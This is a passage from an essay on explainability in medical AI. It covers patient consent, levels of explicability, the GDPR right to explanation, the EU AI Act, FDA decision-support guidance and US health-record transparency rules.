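Bjerring and Busch go further, arguing that a clinician who knows of a more accurate, more reliable and better-informed source has a duty to accept its conclusion, other things being equal. They assume a future tool that beats human experts in all three respects, and don't claim that present tools do. They also cite a study of eye scans in which a network's lead over clinicians shrank considerably once the clinicians had the patient's history and notes. A doctor who disagrees with a tool may have information that the tool wasn't given.

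A tool's validation record doesn't show what a particular flag depends on. The radiologist may know, for example, that the patient has an old scar in one lung. If the flag depends on the scar, she should discount the flag, and if it doesn't, the scar is irrelevant. A faithful explanation could show her which is the case, although the radiologists in Senoner and colleagues' experiment overruled no more wrong outputs with heatmaps than without them.

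Doctors can also disagree for reasons unrelated to a tool's opacity. Durán and Jongsma describe a tool that detects a raised risk of sepsis in premature babies. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both groups believe the tool and put safety first, so no explanation of its calculation would settle when to treat.

### A patient who asks why

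Bjerring and Busch think that patients can lose something even when the tool is right. They imagine a woman whose risk of developing an aggressive breast cancer is estimated by a network at 92%. When she asks "why do I have such a big risk", her doctor can only point to the network's track record. In a second version, the network ranks removing both breasts far above the treatment she prefers, and the doctor can't say why. Bjerring and Busch conclude that she can't make an informed choice, and that this conflicts with patient-centred medicine, in which doctor and patient share information and decide together.

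Blackman and Veerapen reply that patients already accept treatment for idiopathic diseases, which have no known cause, and after diagnoses that doctors reach by ruling out alternatives. They found no literature objecting to consent in such cases, and suspect a double standard. The legal requirements for consent are a separate matter. Durán and Jongsma say that a tool threatens a patient's choice by offering only one treatment, not by being opaque, and that it could list several treatments with their risks.

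A list doesn't answer every worry. Véliz and colleagues point out that a recommendation may contain hidden judgements about how much pain is tolerable or how much a longer life is worth. The manufacturer can disclose some of these judgements at the level of the whole tool. If the developers trained the network to rank treatments by years of survival, it can say so, and the woman will know that the ranking ignores her feelings about surgery.

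Her question about her own risk is harder to answer, and the comparison with idiopathic disease only partly applies. The network gave her 92% because of something in her data, which could be a mistake, such as another patient's family history in her record. Even a careful measurement of the network's average accuracy would not reveal such a mistake. If she learned that the estimate depended mainly on family history, she could correct the record.

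Pierce, Van Biesen and colleagues, who described the semantic black box, take a middle position in *Explainability in medicine in an era of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (2022). They argue that accuracy is enough to justify treating today's patient, provided that everyone knows exactly what the tool's labels mean, but that research into causes should continue for the sake of future patients. Their example is scurvy, which sailors could prevent with citrus fruit long before anyone knew why it worked. But someone who knows only that the fruit works can't tell whether boiled juice will work as well. A new trial could settle that, but someone would first have to suspect that boiling might matter.

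## What must patients and regulators be told?

Doctors need a patient's informed consent before they treat her. Consent is valid only if they disclose the relevant information, she understands it, she is competent to decide, nobody pressures her, and she agrees. Ursin, Lindner and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of explicability for medical artificial intelligence*, examine how much doctors should tell a patient about a tool that helped with her diagnosis. They start from German law, which requires doctors to explain the nature of a procedure, its risks, its chances of success and the alternatives, unless the patient declines this information.

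### Four levels of information

Ursin and colleagues distinguish four levels, each of which answers a different kind of opacity.

| Level | Question | What is opaque without an answer | The doctor's duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Did anyone use an AI system? | That a machine took part at all | Not to deceive the patient |
| Intelligibility | How do AI systems work in general? | How machines learn from examples and classify new cases | To explain general risks, such as biased training data |
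| Interpretability | How does this particular system work? | The tool's data, possible outputs and limits | To identify risks for this patient or her group |
| Explainability | Why did it reach this decision about me? | What led from the input to the output | To be ready to defend or challenge the decision |

These levels classify what a doctor should tell a patient, whereas Creel and Zednik classify what people can know about a program. Interpretability in this sense mostly matches the whole-tool level, and explainability matches the feature and case levels. No level covers weights and internal features, which is reasonable because hardly any patient will ask about them.

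Ursin and colleagues define "interpretability" as how well a person can predict a model's output by understanding its inner workings, which nobody can do for a large network. The term is a little misleading, because the information they list under it is much more modest, and a manufacturer could fit it on two pages. Patients should learn which of their health data the tool uses, what data developers trained it on and how experts labelled them, how accurate the tool is and how this was tested, and how much of the decision is left to the doctor.

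Ursin and colleagues conclude that, of the four levels, doctors always owe patients disclosure. A doctor shouldn't lie when a patient asks about AI, and it would be deceptive to pretend that a diagnosis came from human judgement alone. The other three levels depend on what the patient wants to know and how much is at stake. The stakes are higher if the treatment is invasive or irreversible, or if it may reduce the patient's quality of life.

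Patients can want different kinds of explanation as well as different amounts. Someone who knows a lot about medicine but little about computers may want only the reasons for the diagnosis, while a programmer may want only an account of the software. Doctors also have limited time, and Ursin and colleagues accept that very long explanations for one patient can conflict with duties to others.

### An age estimate and a suspected cancer

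Ursin and colleagues consider disclosure sufficient for software that estimates a person's age from a radiograph, because the estimate doesn't lead to invasive or irreversible treatment or affect quality of life. This seems right for ordinary medical use, but their criteria cover only medical consequences. If an authority used the software to decide whether a young asylum seeker counts as an adult, the estimate could change his life. He would need to know at least how large the software's errors usually are and whether its training data included people like him.

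Their high-risk example is a tool that diagnoses lung cancer from a radiograph, where the diagnosis may lead to surgery or chemotherapy. They think all four levels are appropriate here. The doctor can provide the first three if the manufacturer has published the necessary figures. For the fourth, she could show the patient a heatmap, but this would only show where on the radiograph the evidence is.

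How much that gap matters depends on what else the doctor knows. If a biopsy confirms the cancer and so justifies the operation, the patient loses little when nobody can explain the score. She would lose far more if the score were the only reason for operating. So the fourth level seems most important when the output is the main reason for a treatment, whether or not the treatment is drastic.

Ursin and colleagues believe developers can meet all four levels with current methods. One of their examples is the k-nearest-neighbours model, which stores every training image and gives a new image the most common label among the k images closest to it. These similar images are the reason for the output, unlike the comparison cases that software finds for a neural network afterwards. However, such models are less accurate on images than deep networks.

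Their assessment of the other methods is too generous. They list feature visualisation, which generates images that strongly activate a chosen part of a network, as meeting the fourth level, but they write that it can't explain why a network classified a specific image as cancer. They sort methods by the kind of question each answers, without asking whether the answers are faithful. To support combining methods, they cite a study in which physicians rated explanations of hip fractures out of ten. Heatmaps got 4.4, text got 7.0 and the combination got 8.8, but these ratings measure the physicians' satisfaction, not faithfulness.

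A doctor can tell patients only what she knows about the tool. Kiseleva, Kotzinos and De Hert (2022), in *Transparency of AI in Healthcare as a Multilayered System of Accountabilities*, therefore distinguish between transparency towards patients, transparency towards health professionals, and the records that developers keep for their own use. If a manufacturer hasn't tested its tool on patients over 80, an 85-year-old's consent form can't include how well the tool works for people her age.

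### The right to an explanation in EU data law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people in the EU a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a machine makes an important decision about them. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union decided that this is a binding right to an explanation. Ursin and colleagues had written in 2023 that it was not, because the word "explanation" appeared only in a recital, an introductory passage of the law.

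The case began when a mobile phone company refused an Austrian customer a contract for €10 a month. The credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had automatically assessed her and found her not creditworthy. It told her only that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight, and the score it sent her suggested her credit was very good. An expert for a court in Vienna thought she should also get the formula, her value for each factor, and a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

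The Court of Justice recognised a "genuine right to an explanation", so that people can understand an automated decision before they contest it. It also said what the explanation must be like:

- It has to describe the procedure and principles that the company actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her data it used.
- It has to be concise and easy to understand. A complex formula doesn't meet this requirement, and neither does a detailed description of every step.
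- The company can't avoid giving an explanation because the calculation is complex.
- It may be enough to tell the person how far different data would have led to a different result.

The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that the person must be able to understand which of her data the company used and how.

Ursin and colleagues call this the fourth level, explainability. Developers can reach it for a tool with a few named inputs. "With a blood pressure of 130 instead of 150, the tool would not have flagged you" is short, and anyone with access to the tool can check it. But several equally small changes may have the same effect, and the judgment doesn't settle which one a company should name.

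The requirement is harder to meet for the radiograph classifier. A counterfactual would be an altered image, and the patient would need a radiologist to interpret it. If "principles actually applied" means the rule the network learned, nobody can state it. The Court probably didn't intend anything so strict, since it suggested a counterfactual could be enough. But the word "actually" seems to rule out a written rationale that gives plausible medical reasons and omits what decided the output.

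Companies can't refuse to disclose information just because their software is a trade secret. They have to show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's and decides how much the person may see. A regulator can therefore learn much more about a tool than the patient does, including a formula that would be useless to her.

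### When is a clinical decision automated?

This right covers decisions that are based "solely" on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. If a radiologist sees an oedema flag, examines the image and makes her own diagnosis, that decision would normally fall outside it. If a hospital's software moves patients with low scores down the surgical waiting list and nobody reviews the cases, the right would probably apply.

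The difficult cases are those where a person formally decides but almost always follows the machine. In the 2023 SCHUFA case, the Court treated a credit score as an automated decision in itself if another company "draws strongly" on it when making or ending a contract, as the law firm Arthur Cox explains in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*. By analogy, the rule might still apply when a radiologist confirms every flag within two seconds. But SCHUFA concerned contracts, and it doesn't establish how strongly a clinician would have to rely on a score.

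The GDPR gives health data extra protection. Solely automated decisions may use them only with the person's explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest, and both cases require safeguards. Hospitals therefore have good reason to keep a clinician involved, but most patients will then have no right to an explanation under the Dun & Bradstreet judgment. This is odd, because a clinician who accepts nearly everything the tool suggests may protect the patient very little.

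The GDPR gives patients access to their personal data whether or not a decision is automated, and the Court of Justice treats this access as the way to make sure the data are correct. A patient could use it to discover that her record contains someone else's family history.

### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets duties for the companies that make AI systems and for the "deployers" that use them, such as hospitals. Medical software counts as high-risk if it is a medical device that an independent body must assess before sale.

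Under Article 13, makers of high-risk systems must design them so that deployers can interpret the output and use it appropriately. They must also supply instructions covering the intended purpose, accuracy, known risks and, where appropriate, performance for particular groups of people. The instructions must include information that helps explain an output only where applicable. These requirements mainly concern Ursin and colleagues' third level, interpretability, and makers can meet them with good testing and clear writing. Kiseleva and colleagues complained that the 2021 draft left open what it means to "interpret" an output, and the final Act doesn't define it either.

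Article 14, on human oversight, requires makers to build a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override it. This again calls for the third level, along with any available interpretation tools. Giving a radiologist a button to reject a flag is much easier than getting her to recognise which flags to reject. In the trials, heatmaps and written rationales didn't reliably make clinicians better at recognising them.

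Article 86 is the closest the Act comes to the fourth level. It gives people the right to clear and meaningful explanations of the role an AI system played in a decision and the decision's main elements. The right applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike the GDPR rule, it also covers decisions that a human makes with the help of the system's output.

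But Article 86 covers only systems listed in Annex III of the Act, and most diagnostic tools are high-risk for a different reason, namely that they are medical devices. The annex does include some systems used in health care:

- systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential services, including health care
- systems that assess risks and set prices for life and health insurance
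- systems that classify emergency calls, set priorities for sending ambulances, or triage emergency patients

Annex III probably covers the software that analyses emergency calls in Copenhagen, but it does not cover the radiograph classifier or the tool that finds lung cancer. The Act's duty to tell people that a high-risk system is helping to make a decision about them is also limited to Annex III. So for most diagnostic tools, neither duty gives patients even the disclosure that Ursin and colleagues think every patient is owed, and patients have to rely on national consent law for it.

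Where Article 86 does apply, its requirements are moderate. A hospital could say that the triage software put a patient in the second-highest category, that a nurse confirmed this, and that the main reasons were the patient's pulse and breathing rate. The first two statements are easy to provide. How hard the third is depends on whether the hospital means the nurse's reasons or the software's. To give the software's reasons, it would need an attribution or a counterfactual that someone has checked.

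An amending law, the Omnibus, has postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that it took effect on 27 July 2026 and moved these duties to 2 December 2027 for the systems in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products such as medical devices. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the postponed duties, so it is less clear when patients can start to rely on it.

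### When software escapes the FDA

In the United States, how well a tool explains itself can determine whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates it at all. Under a law of 2016, decision-support software is not a medical device if it meets four conditions:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or patterns such as an electrocardiogram.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as symptoms, single test results or clinical guidelines.
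3. It gives recommendations to a health professional without replacing her judgement.
4. It enables her to review the basis of the recommendations independently, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them.

The FDA explains how it applies these conditions in *Clinical Decision Support Software*, non-binding guidance that it issued on 6 January 2026 and reissued with a small correction on 29 January. The radiograph classifier analyses an image, so it is a device however well anyone explains it. A sepsis alarm is also a device, partly because the FDA thinks a clinician making an urgent decision is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the alarm.

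The FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth condition by stating the tool's purpose, intended users, intended patients and inputs. They should also describe in plain language the general method, the data it is based on and the results of validation studies. The output should show relevant facts about the individual patient, including missing or unexpected values. Most of this belongs to the third level, but the FDA also wants clinicians to understand how the software applied its logic to the patient, which belongs to the fourth level.

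One of the FDA's examples is a program that lists treatment options for end-stage kidney disease by following a clinical guideline. It meets the fourth condition because it shows how the patient's data match the guideline's criteria and whether any data are missing. Its explanation can be exact because the guideline is the rule the software applies.

The other program suggests follow-up options after a mammogram, using the radiologist's written report and other records. Developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites, and the clinician has enough time to think. The software still counts as a device because she can't see which information it considered, how representative the data were, or which key variables influenced the recommendation.

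A developer could try to list the missing variables using a feature attribution method such as SHAP, but models that work quite differently can share the same list. The FDA says developers may need to test whether users can work with the information, but it doesn't recommend testing whether a list of key variables is faithful to the model. Current methods can fully meet the fourth condition for a program that follows written rules, but for a complex model they can meet its wording and the clinician may still misunderstand what drove the recommendation.

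A successful explanation reduces oversight, because software that meets all four conditions doesn't need the FDA's authorisation. The theory is that the clinician will check each recommendation herself, but the trials give this only weak support. The theory is more convincing for a drug-interaction warning that links to the drug's label than for a model with hundreds of inputs.

In 2024 the FDA and the Canadian and British regulators published transparency principles for software that is a medical device. They advise makers to tell users about a device's intended use, development and performance, and its logic when that is available. This amounts to the third level, with the fourth as an extra, and makers can already meet it. Approval doesn't seem to have required a full explanation. Kiseleva and colleagues cite a count of 222 AI-based devices approved in the US and 240 in Europe between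 2015 and 2020, and radiology has more of them than any other field.

### Predictive tools in health records

Many predictive tools run inside electronic health record software. A different US agency, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), certifies that software, and health care providers need certified software to earn higher Medicare payments. In late 2023 ONC finalised the HTI-1 rule, which The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) describes as the first federal transparency requirement for predictive AI in certified records.

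HTI-1 required developers to disclose 31 facts, known as source attributes, about each predictive tool. According to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), these included who developed and funded the tool, its intended use, the uses it was not meant for, and descriptions of its training and test data. Users had to have access to a plain-language version within the record software. The California Attorney General's Office (2026) compared the result, often called a model card, to a nutrition label.

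These requirements belong to the third level and need no explanation method, because developers only have to write down what they did and what they found. The agency is nevertheless abolishing them through a new rule, HTI-5, which appeared in the Federal Register on 28 October 2026 and takes effect on 28 December, with some parts following on 1 January 2027. Legal 500's *ONC's HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) reports that the rule removes all the source-attribute requirements and the duty to manage the risks of predictive tools.

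In proposing the change, the agency cited a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness and the White House's policy of deregulation, according to the law firm Reed Smith in *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*. Trials have hardly tested this kind of information. But a model card also helps the people who choose and monitor a tool, a benefit that a trial measuring only bedside decisions would miss. For example, a hospital that doesn't know which patients' data the developers used for training will find it harder to decide which groups to test locally.

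Developers still have other duties. National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026) advises them to check their customer contracts, the FDA's requirements and anti-discrimination laws. Developers who want to keep a predictive tool outside the FDA's device rules must still meet the fourth condition by describing the tool's inputs, data and validation. For other tools, a hospital can ask for the same 31 facts in the purchase contract.
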